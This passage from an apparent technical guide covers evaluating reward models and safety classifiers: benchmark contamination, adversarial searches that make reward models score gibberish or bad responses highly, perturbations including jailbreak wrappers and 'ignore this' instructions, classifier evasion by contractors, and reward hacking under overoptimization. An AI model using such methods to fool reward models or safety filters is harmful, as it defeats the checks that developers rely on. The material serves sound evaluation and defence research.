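| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with the extra 14 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 | 21 |
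| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 | 7 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 | 9 |
| First generation, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 | 8 or 9 |
| First generation, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 | 9 |

All five models did worse, perhaps because the repeated letters make the final answer easier to find, but the 13.6-point drop needs a further explanation. Wang concluded that the model whose score fell that far had overfitted the JudgeBench template substantially more than the others. He said that contamination was possible "but not definitively" shown, and that the test was far from perfect.

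The test is also small. The model with the extra data lost a net 14 more items than the otherwise similar V2 model, but Wang didn't report how many judgements changed in each direction. If neither model got any new items right after the change, and their errors were independent, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which would rarely happen by luck. If each model also got ten new items right, with the same net losses, the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors.

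The training prompts probably didn't contain the instruction word for word. The sentence containing it has 15 words, and the Skywork team says it removed any training pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. Even if the filter worked as described, the model could have learned from a reworded version, or from responses that end in repeated letters.

The model might also have learned to rely on any clearly marked final answer. A developer could test this by replacing the five letters with a different marker, such as brackets around the answer. If accuracy recovers, the model relies on clear markers in general; if not, it has probably learned this particular format.

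For someone choosing between the two V2 models built on Llama, the new scores matter more than the cause. The model with the extra data led by nine items on the original version and trailed by five on the altered one. It is sensible to conclude that its lead on this section has disappeared, but a five-item difference could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that the other model is better.

### The Skywork team's later checks and an independent test

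The Skywork team comes closest to a reply in a revised version of its paper, where it reports that a second search found no further contamination. The team looked for matching runs of 5 to 13 words, this time in responses as well as prompts, and used a language model to dismiss matches caused by common phrases. This search was much stricter than the first, though it could still miss paraphrases.

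The revision also addresses Wang's complaint about policy training. Policies trained with the V2 models did better than those trained with the first-generation models. In a separate human evaluation, the Llama-based V2 model trained without the extra pairs agreed with people's judgements 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. The developer reported these results itself, but they are hard to explain if the model had learned only benchmark quirks.

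That model also has the highest score, 84.1, in Malik and colleagues' table of top reward models on RewardBench 2. The benchmark came out only about a month before the V2 models, so their developers had little time to train on it.

An independent test gave a very different result. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts that they had rewritten to reduce the risk of contamination. For every two reward models, they picked the ten pairs of responses on which the models' scores differed most, for 450 pairs in all. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better. The same V2 model came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs, and two other V2 models came seventh and ninth. The larger first-generation Skywork model came first, with 91.6%.

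Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks overestimate how well the V2 model handles new cases. But the 24.9% figure doesn't measure its accuracy on ordinary responses, because the pairs were selected for strong disagreement between two reward models. When one model is right, the other is usually wrong, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. Each rate is also based on only 90 pairs, and no people checked Claude's decisions.

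Three V2 models with different base models did poorly, which suggests that the cause is something in their shared training. It could be overfitting to benchmarks, or preferences that differ from Claude's. Having people label the disputed pairs would help to settle this. Luo and colleagues didn't test the version with the extra 14 million pairs, so their results aren't evidence for or against Wang's finding.

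### When the training data is secret

Lambert could find the first Skywork overlap because the team had published its data. The team kept the V2 data private, so Wang had to rely on an indirect test. He argues that public benchmarks favour developers who keep their training data private. These developers can train on test items with little risk of discovery, while those who publish their data invite scrutiny and may receive a warning flag. The incentive to keep data private is real, though Wang has a stake in the argument because he has published open preference data himself.

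He compares the situation to George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see, so sellers of good cars leave the market. In the same way, careful developers might stop publishing open reward models if less careful ones keep beating them.

Wang suggests labelling every leaderboard entry by how much its developer has disclosed, so that developers can no longer avoid a mark by hiding their data. This would take little effort, but buyers still wouldn't know which of the closed models are sound. In the longer term, he favours private test data, or using each reward model to train the same policy, which he admits would take a lot of computing.

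*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces another reward-model benchmark and gives preference to evaluating open models with disclosed training data. Its test items come from the validation portions of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training. This lowers the risk of accidental overlap, but a developer who wants a higher score can still train on those items.

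## Searching for inputs on which a leading model fails

A developer who can't rely on public benchmarks can write new test items, but what the items measure depends on how the developer chooses them. Items drawn at random from the intended use give an estimate of how often a candidate makes mistakes. Altered copies of existing items, like the JudgeBench questions without their repeated letters, test whether a candidate relies on features that shouldn't matter. A search for inputs on which the candidate fails gives some idea of its worst case.

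The worst case matters most when something will push the model towards inputs on which it fails. Reinforcement learning does this to reward models, and people do it to safety classifiers when they try to get harmful requests past them. A reward model that only grades ordinary responses faces much less of this pressure, so the developer may need to know only its average error.

### What 3,000 items without a failure can show

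Suppose a safety classifier catches all of 3,000 harmful requests drawn at random. If its true miss rate is $p$, the probability of no misses is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. In general, after no failures in $n$ random items, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

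A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 misses in a million harmful requests. The limit also applies only to requests drawn in the same way as the test items. Someone who rewrites a request until it gets through isn't drawing at random, so testing on the 3,000 items doesn't show how soon that person will succeed.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They tested the Llama-based Skywork V2 reward model that has the highest score in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 table. For each of 100 prompts, the model scored eight strings of random tokens, and none of the 800 strings scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of such strings would outscore GPT-5's answer.

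They then trained a language model to find strings that the reward model scored highly. In one version of the experiment, all 800 resulting strings scored above GPT-5's answers, although people can easily see that the strings are gibberish. The average score was −3.4 for random strings, 17.5 for GPT-5's answers and 43.8 for the strings the trained model found.

The two results are compatible, because high-scoring gibberish can be very rare among random strings and still be easy to find with feedback. But the search passed the language model's output through a fixed scrambling of its vocabulary, and had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The experiment therefore shows that the failures exist, but an ordinary policy might never write anything similar during normal training.

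### Changing the wording but not the right answer

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered items from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the better response better:

- Nine changes use fixed templates. They add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random Twitter handle or link, or an empty phrase such as "and true is true". Others quote the correct response before or after the prompt with an instruction to ignore it, or put the prompt into one of two simple letter-shift ciphers.
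- Ten imitate noise in real text: a paraphrase, repeated translation into Spanish and back, conversion to speech and back, lookalike characters from other alphabets, five kinds of typing error and a deleted word.
- Nine apply to one subject. Four alter Python programs, one swaps the format of the final answers in maths, and four put a known jailbreak prompt around a harmful request.

The tests covered ten leading models from December 2024. Seven output a score, and the other three are language models that choose between two responses. These are the ranking accuracies of three of the scoring models before and after nine of the changes. The starting accuracies vary because each change applies to a different part of RewardBench. Chance accuracy is 50%.

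| Change | Skywork 8B | Skywork 27B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91% → 92% | 79% → 77% | 92% → 91% |
| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 88% → 82% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 88% → 80% |
| Lookalike characters | 90% → 59% | 83% → 63% | 88% → 53% |
| Correct response quoted before the prompt | 91% → 82% | 79% → 64% | 92% → 83% |
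| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 94% → 95% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 80% → 60% | 96% → 94% |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 96% → 56% |
| One of the four jailbreak prompts | 91% → 90% | 93% → 79% | 87% → 32% |

The maths row reflects a shortcut in RewardBench itself, where every correct maths response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under the heading "# Answer". The smaller Skywork model and InternLM2-20B scored one point apart before the swap. Afterwards InternLM2-20B led by 22 points, so the Skywork model had probably learned to favour the box. A developer comparing the two on the original items would have seen no sign of this.

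The two rows with comments show a similar result for code. Python ignores comments, but when they contradicted the code, the smaller Skywork model mostly followed the comments. It was unaffected when both programs had the same comments.

Wu and colleagues also report that the scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original items lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of the seven models started at 91% or 92% on the full benchmark and a small change could reorder them. The results for the larger Skywork model also need some caution, because it got only 79% of the unaltered items right, while its published RewardBench score is 94.3. RewardBench averages its results differently, but that probably can't explain the whole gap, so the way the researchers ran the model may have lowered its accuracy.

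Some of the altered items may have changed more than intended, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and the researchers checked only a few by hand. Even when a change did not affect the ranking, it often shifted the scores by a lot, which could make reinforcement learning less stable.

### Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to be less sensitive to wording. They used responses with human ratings instead of preference pairs, and had a language model paraphrase each response. If $r$ is the reward model's score, $s$ the human rating, $y$ the original response and $\tilde{y}$ its paraphrase, training minimises

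$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\alpha$ is 10 in the main experiments. The second term is the regularization, a penalty for scoring the two versions differently. Suppose people rated a response 3.0, and the reward model gives it 3.2 but gives its paraphrase 2.2. The first term is only 0.04, while the second is 10, so training works mainly on closing the gap between the two versions.

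The researchers compared this with standard training and with simply adding the paraphrases as extra examples. Each cell gives accuracy on the original items and then on the altered ones, averaged over the changes:

| Part of RewardBench | Standard | Paraphrases added | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
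| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

A developer choosing by the original benchmark would pick the standard model in every row. On the altered items, the regularized model is best in three of the four rows. The exception is safety, where it does worse than the standard model on both the original and altered items, perhaps because its training data contained no examples specifically about safety. The regularized model's accuracy drops less partly because it starts lower, so accuracy on the altered items is a better guide than the size of the drop.

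The regularized model was trained only on paraphrases, but its score also dropped less under the other kinds of change. On the chat items, those changes lowered its score by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the model without regularization. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to handle paraphrases.

The researchers tested whether the difference mattered in use by running best-of-64 with each reward model and, separately, by training policies on the responses that best-of-64 selected. A language model judged the results and preferred those from the regularized model in up to 59% of comparisons. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the figures were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 and 52% for the trained policies. With 100 to 250 pairs in each comparison, 52% could easily be luck. The judge was also the language model that had written the paraphrases, so it may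 share some preferences with the regularized model. Regularization probably gives a real but modest benefit for best-of-64.

### Searching for bad responses that score well

Altered items can reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test for. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, a method that searches for weaknesses automatically. The difficulty is that a high score alone doesn't show that anything is wrong, because the response may simply be good. Adv-RM therefore uses a second reward model for comparison:

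1. The researchers rescale both reward models so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. A language model writes responses to ordinary prompts, and both reward models score them.
3. If the reward model under test scores a response above its average for that prompt, the language model earns that score minus about ten times the second reward model's score. Otherwise it earns a large penalty.
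4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to earn more.
5. The researchers keep the responses that beat the average and on which the two reward models disagree far more than they do on ordinary responses.

Suppose the average score for a prompt is 0. A good answer that scores 1.0 on the tested model and 0.8 on the second gets a reward of 1.0 − (10 × 0.8) = −7. A strange answer that scores 0.5 and −2.0 gets 0.5 − (10 × −2.0) = 20.5, so training moves towards the strange answer. The heavy weight on the second model matters because a search that rewarded plain disagreement could settle on responses that both models score highly but one scores higher. With equal weights, the success rate in one experiment fell from 93% to 16%.

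Disagreement doesn't prove that a response is bad, since the second reward model could be wrong. Bukharin and colleagues first tested whether disagreement indicates low quality in an artificial setting, where a third reward model supplied the training labels and so defined true quality. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the responses that the search found. Large disagreements were a useful warning there, but small ones gave very little information about quality.

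For three leading reward models there was no such definition of quality, so the researchers paired each response from the search with an ordinary one that the reward model had scored lower. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing where the responses came from. Two language models also judged pairs, and a verdict counted only if it was the same in both orders. The table shows how often the judges disagreed with the reward model and preferred the ordinary response:

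| Reward model tested | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, original data | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Replacing words with synonyms, or training a policy for too long against the reward model, succeeded in only 13–24% of cases according to the human judges. The 24% from Llama 405B in the middle row shows why human judgement is worth paying for, since that judge comes from the same family as the reward model and may well misjudge the same text.

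The search found different weaknesses in different models, though it had not been set up to look for any of them. The Skywork model could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. The 70B Nemotron model sometimes rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340B Nemotron model rewarded text without punctuation.

### What retraining on the failures changed

Bukharin and colleagues paired each failure with an ordinary response that had an above-average score, and labelled the ordinary response as the better one. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer found failures. Adding many more pairs made the resulting policies worse, possibly because the failures were too similar to each other.

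With the retrained reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many training steps before their quality fell. Their best quality rose only slightly in the artificial setting, so the main gain was more room for error in deciding when to stop training. The reward model's RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, a difference that would influence few people choosing between the two models.

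The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. It can't find a flaw that both reward models share, and the last round shows only that the retrained model resists this particular search.

A stronger search may find failures that a weaker one missed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers reward models and models that rank search results. One form of training in its experiments seemed to give good protection, but much of that protection disappeared when the attack could explore more alternatives at each step and run for longer. A claim that a search found nothing is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *ARES* (2026), which looks for cases where a policy and its reward model fail together, sets a limit of 15,000 attempts.

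Other recent methods try to describe the weakness instead of only collecting examples. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and tests them by altering the responses. From 50 pairs, it identified six likely biases in one reward model, including preferences for redundant detail and impressive-sounding language. A developer can check a description like that on new items more easily than they can check a nonsense string.

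### Searching for harmful text that a classifier passes

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried a similar approach on a safety classifier, with people doing most of the searching. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, they trained a classifier to read a story excerpt and flag any continuation in which a character was injured. Their very cautious cut-off flagged about a quarter of harmless continuations but hardly affected the quality of the stories that got through.

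Contractors then wrote injuries that the classifier missed. Some worked by hand, and others had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers also had a language model paraphrase earlier successes. They retrained the classifier on all of these and measured how long it took to find another failure:

| | Original classifier | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
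| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| By hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On random text, the retraining made no measurable difference. The researchers paid for labels on 100,033 new continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, and a version from partway through the project missed three. Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with true miss rates from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a test of this size couldn't rank the classifiers. The researchers could rank them by the time needed to find a failure.

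The doubling was less reassuring than it first appeared. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a passage that the final classifier passed, although it described an explicit, violent death. The team then said its first public account had been too positive. It suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' habits, since many had reused a few simple tricks.

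The team had also tried to train a language model to carry out the attacks, but failed. Adv-RM and the gibberish search later succeeded at this for reward models, where each attempt gets a score that the search can try to improve. People may still have to confirm the failures, and for some classifiers even they may be unable to. Intentional misbehaviour by an AI agent is especially hard to label, because hiding the signs of intent from a classifier also removes the evidence a person would need to tell a deliberate act from a mistake.

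### Whether the test is fair to every candidate

Test items found by searching for one model's failures bias a comparison against that model. It fails on all of them because they were chosen that way, while its rivals may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. Bukharin and colleagues found that failures transferred only weakly from the Skywork model to the others, and not at all between the two Nemotron models.

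The objection is right about comparing candidates on one such set, but a developer can search against each finalist with the same effort and then test every finalist on every set. In this invented example, each search continued until it had found 100 failures:

| | Candidate A fails | Candidate B fails | Time to find the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items found against A | 100 | 30 | 20 hours |
| Items found against B | 80 | 100 | 50 hours |

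B would look 70 points better if only the first set were used, and A would look 20 points better if only the second were. Both comparisons are misleading because each set was chosen so that one candidate would fail. The informative figures are B's 30% failure rate on the first set, A's 80% failure rate on the second, and the search times, all of which favour B. A shares most of B's weaknesses and has many others that B lacks.

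Ziegler and colleagues found this pattern. The final classifier caught most of the descriptions of injuries written to fool earlier versions, while those written to fool the final classifier also fooled the earlier versions nearly as well. The retraining had removed old weaknesses without adding many new ones. To keep the effort equal across classifiers, the researchers assigned each contractor a random classifier each day without saying which one it was.

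A search can still test some candidates less thoroughly than others when it spends equal effort on each. With a method like Adv-RM, a candidate that shares its training data with the second reward model may also share its flaws, which would make it look more robust than it is. The developer should use a second model that isn't closely related to any of the finalists. The developer should also consider how severe the failures are, not just how quickly the search finds them, because a classifier that misses a vague hint of injury is less worrying than one that misses an explicit description.

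### What happens once the items are public

Published failures are a fixed set, so developers can train on them or use them to choose between candidate models. A reward model trained on all 28 changes in reWordBench might score well there and still fail on a change it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues partly avoided this by training only on paraphrases and testing on everything else. A developer can do the same by keeping some kinds of change out of training.

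Publishing the search method and running it again on each new candidate is better than reusing old failures. In *CART* (2026), which tests language models and not classifiers, a search that started from fixed test cases and adapted to each model's answers usually produced a higher failure rate than repeating the cases. Old failures remain useful for checking that a known weakness hasn't returned, but passing those tests is weak evidence that a model has no other weaknesses.

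Developers can also overfit to the search itself. Picking the candidate that fails least often invites the winner's curse. If ten independent candidates are equally weak, and each attempt to make one fail has a 50% chance of success, then after 50 attempts against each, the best of the ten will appear about 11 percentage points more robust than it is. Retraining against the same search also biases the result, since the model may learn to handle only the kinds of input that search tends to produce. The developer should therefore use a different search method for the final check, ideally run by people who had no part in the training.

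## Testing a reward model by the policy it trains

A search for failures can reveal a reward model's weaknesses, but not whether a policy will run into them during training. Developers can test this directly by training a policy with each candidate reward model and measuring how good the policy's responses are. This takes far more compute than scoring a test set, so they need to know how well a test score predicts the quality of those responses.

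### How a rare error can take over

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour the responses that the reward model scores highest, and a test set may contain hardly any of these. A reward model with a small test error can therefore have a large regret, which is the true quality lost by using it instead of a better one. A 2024 paper by Fluri and co-authors, cited in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, is subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret".

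An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a policy answers a maths question correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 39.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, it just repeats the question. The reward model gives 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a wrong one and, because of a flaw, 3 to a repeated question. A developer tests it on pairs of the policy's own responses, each with one correct and one incorrect response. Only one incorrect response in 400 is a repeated question, so the ranking accuracy is 99.75%. Best-of-N then gives these results:

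| N | Average reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 8 | 1.02 | 99% |
| 100 | 1.19 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | 0% |

The reward model works almost perfectly at N = 8, but at N = 1,000 the user would be better off without it, even though the average reward has more than doubled. Reinforcement learning can cause the same harm without drawing thousands of responses to one prompt, because each repeated question that earns a reward of 3 makes the policy more likely to repeat questions.

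### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers had often seen true quality rise and then fall in this way, and in 2022 Gao and co-authors measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs, used them to optimize a policy, and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

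They measured the policy's movement by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero when the two give every response the same probability and grows as they differ. For best-of-N there is a formula, using natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

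The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain, and $\beta$ describes how quickly overoptimization eats into it. Each method has its own coefficients. For best-of-N, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

| N | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

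The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, then tested it at N = 60,000, where its prediction was still accurate. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the formulas could predict the peak for other sizes. The formulas are less useful for choosing between candidates with different training data and base models, because nobody knows a candidate's coefficients before optimizing a policy with it.

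KL divergence isn't a common scale for reinforcement learning and best-of-N. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a developer can't use KL divergence to convert a value of N into an equivalent number of training steps. In these experiments, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy worked like stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

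### How well accuracy predicts best-of-N results

Testing reward models with best-of-N takes little compute because they can all score the same batch of responses. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way. A version of Tulu 3, a language model from Ai2, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing evaluations, including maths, code and general knowledge. The team then measured the quality of the responses that each reward model scored highest. The reward models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their scores on RewardBench 2.

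Wen and colleagues found a weaker relation in a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, after randomly swapping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they calculated

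$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is average true quality, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized with the candidate and $\pi^*$ is the one optimized with the true measure. If the starting policy scores 2.0, the true measure raises it to 5.0 and the candidate raises it to 4.1, the ratio is 0.7, and the candidate has lost 30% of the possible gain.

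The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy outcome was 0.75, but the most accurate reward model often did not produce the best policy. Its average reciprocal rank was 0.63, where always coming first would give 1 and always second would give 0.5. Accuracy in one subject could also be a poor predictor of policy results in another. Policy results in maths had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths items, but only 0.24 with accuracy on code.

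Ranking accuracy at least compares responses to the same prompt. A developer who has ratings instead of pairs may calculate one correlation across all prompts, which can be badly misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the highest-scoring response for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

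Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. GPT-5's scores partly reflected which prompts had better responses overall, but this doesn't help to choose among four responses to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of pairs tied. Landesberg gives the example of four responses with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives them all the same score, choosing among them at random gives an average quality of 0.74, the same as having no judge.

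When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, it achieved 61% of the possible improvement on 7,000 pairs, up from 21% when it scored them separately. The set included 500 easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent when GPT-5 chose among four responses with a limited number of comparisons. Landesberg took as given the reference scores from an earlier project, and errors in them would lower all these figures. Most reward models give finely graded scores that rarely tie, but a correlation across prompts can overstate their quality in the same way. The share of the possible improvement is a better measure for anyone who plans to use best-of-N.

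### How well accuracy predicts the results of training

When Wen and colleagues used PPO instead of best-of-N, the rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.61. The test pairs on which accuracy best predicted the outcome also changed, from pairs with a middling and a poor response to pairs with a very good and a middling one. The researchers suggest that PPO moves the policy further, into a range where most responses are good and the reward model has to distinguish between them.

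Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu 3 model with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. These policies roughly matched the 60.3 of an existing Tulu 3 model trained directly on preference pairs. RewardBench 2 scores were therefore useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing among the better ones.

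Some of the top-scoring reward models did much worse, often failing to improve the policy at all. They were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu 3 model. Both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, so choosing a reward model from the same broad family isn't enough. Results also suffered when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than those used for PPO. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the drift penalty. They advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from their own language model, instead of using the finished reward model.

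The PPE paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, is the only one of these studies to measure outcomes with human votes. Frick and colleagues chose nine reward models with high RewardBench scores. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, all written by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with another of the 16. They then trained a separate copy of the same Llama model on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs without generating new responses. Over six days, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies.

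| Reward model used for training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 |
| None (original Llama model) | 1178 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 1172 |

Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model came last, and the smaller InternLM2 model beat the larger one. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome.

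Accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE was the best predictor of how well the trained policy performed, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models, instead of individual responses, had almost no correlation with the policy's performance. Giving more weight to a reward model's weakest categories raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category.

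With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures and subjects and picked out the highest correlations, so the winner's curse applies to their choice of test. The test labels, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena, so accuracy on PPE may be a less useful guide for a product whose users want different things than Chatbot Arena's users do.

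### Why the most accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores, which ranking accuracy does not measure. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across the responses a particular policy tends to write.

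Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of three responses. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both rank the responses the same way, but the first has 400 times the variance. With the second, the policy gains almost nothing by changing its behaviour, so training is slow. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to $(\text{variance})^{-1/3}$, which grows as the variance shrinks. In this example, the limit is about seven times as long for the second reward model.

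Multiplying all of the second model's scores by 20 would remove the difference, so the researchers first put all the reward models' scores on a common scale. They then compare how well each model separates this policy's responses relative to how widely its scores vary in general.

For their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality and trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. Five of the reward models differed in how many of their training prompts came with responses from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The researchers made another reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave it perfect accuracy but low variance.

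| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training responses from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself. After one epoch, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

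The negative figures don't mean that accuracy does harm. They come from only about half a dozen reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but slow. With longer training, policies that used imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and some got worse. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters.

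Variance also depends on the policy. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and the best reward model varied by policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most reward, but their true quality did not improve the most.

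Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, whose authors include several from the earlier study, looked at which errors matter. In the simplified policies they analysed, training raises or lowers each response's underlying score, which determines its probability, at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the policy's average reward. Errors then fall into three groups:

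- A harmful error gives a bad response a high reward, or one high enough that the policy lingers on it.
- A benign error has almost no effect, either because the response still scores below the policy's average or because the policy hardly ever writes it.
- A beneficial error gives a low reward to a mediocre response that would otherwise have distracted the policy from a better one.

An error in the reward model can help the policy. Suppose a policy writes the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. A response's rate is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which gives 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one, about 26 times as high. The policy will concentrate on the mediocre response and may stay there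 for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best response has a positive rate.

The same formula helps explain the earlier example of the repeated question. At the start, the rate for correct answers is about 100 times the rate for repeated questions, because the policy very rarely repeats the question. The error is therefore benign in a short run. As the policy approaches 100% correct answers, its average reward approaches 1, so correct answers gain almost nothing more, while a repeated question still earns 2 above the average. With enough training, repeated questions can replace correct answers.

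### Scoring errors by the harm they do

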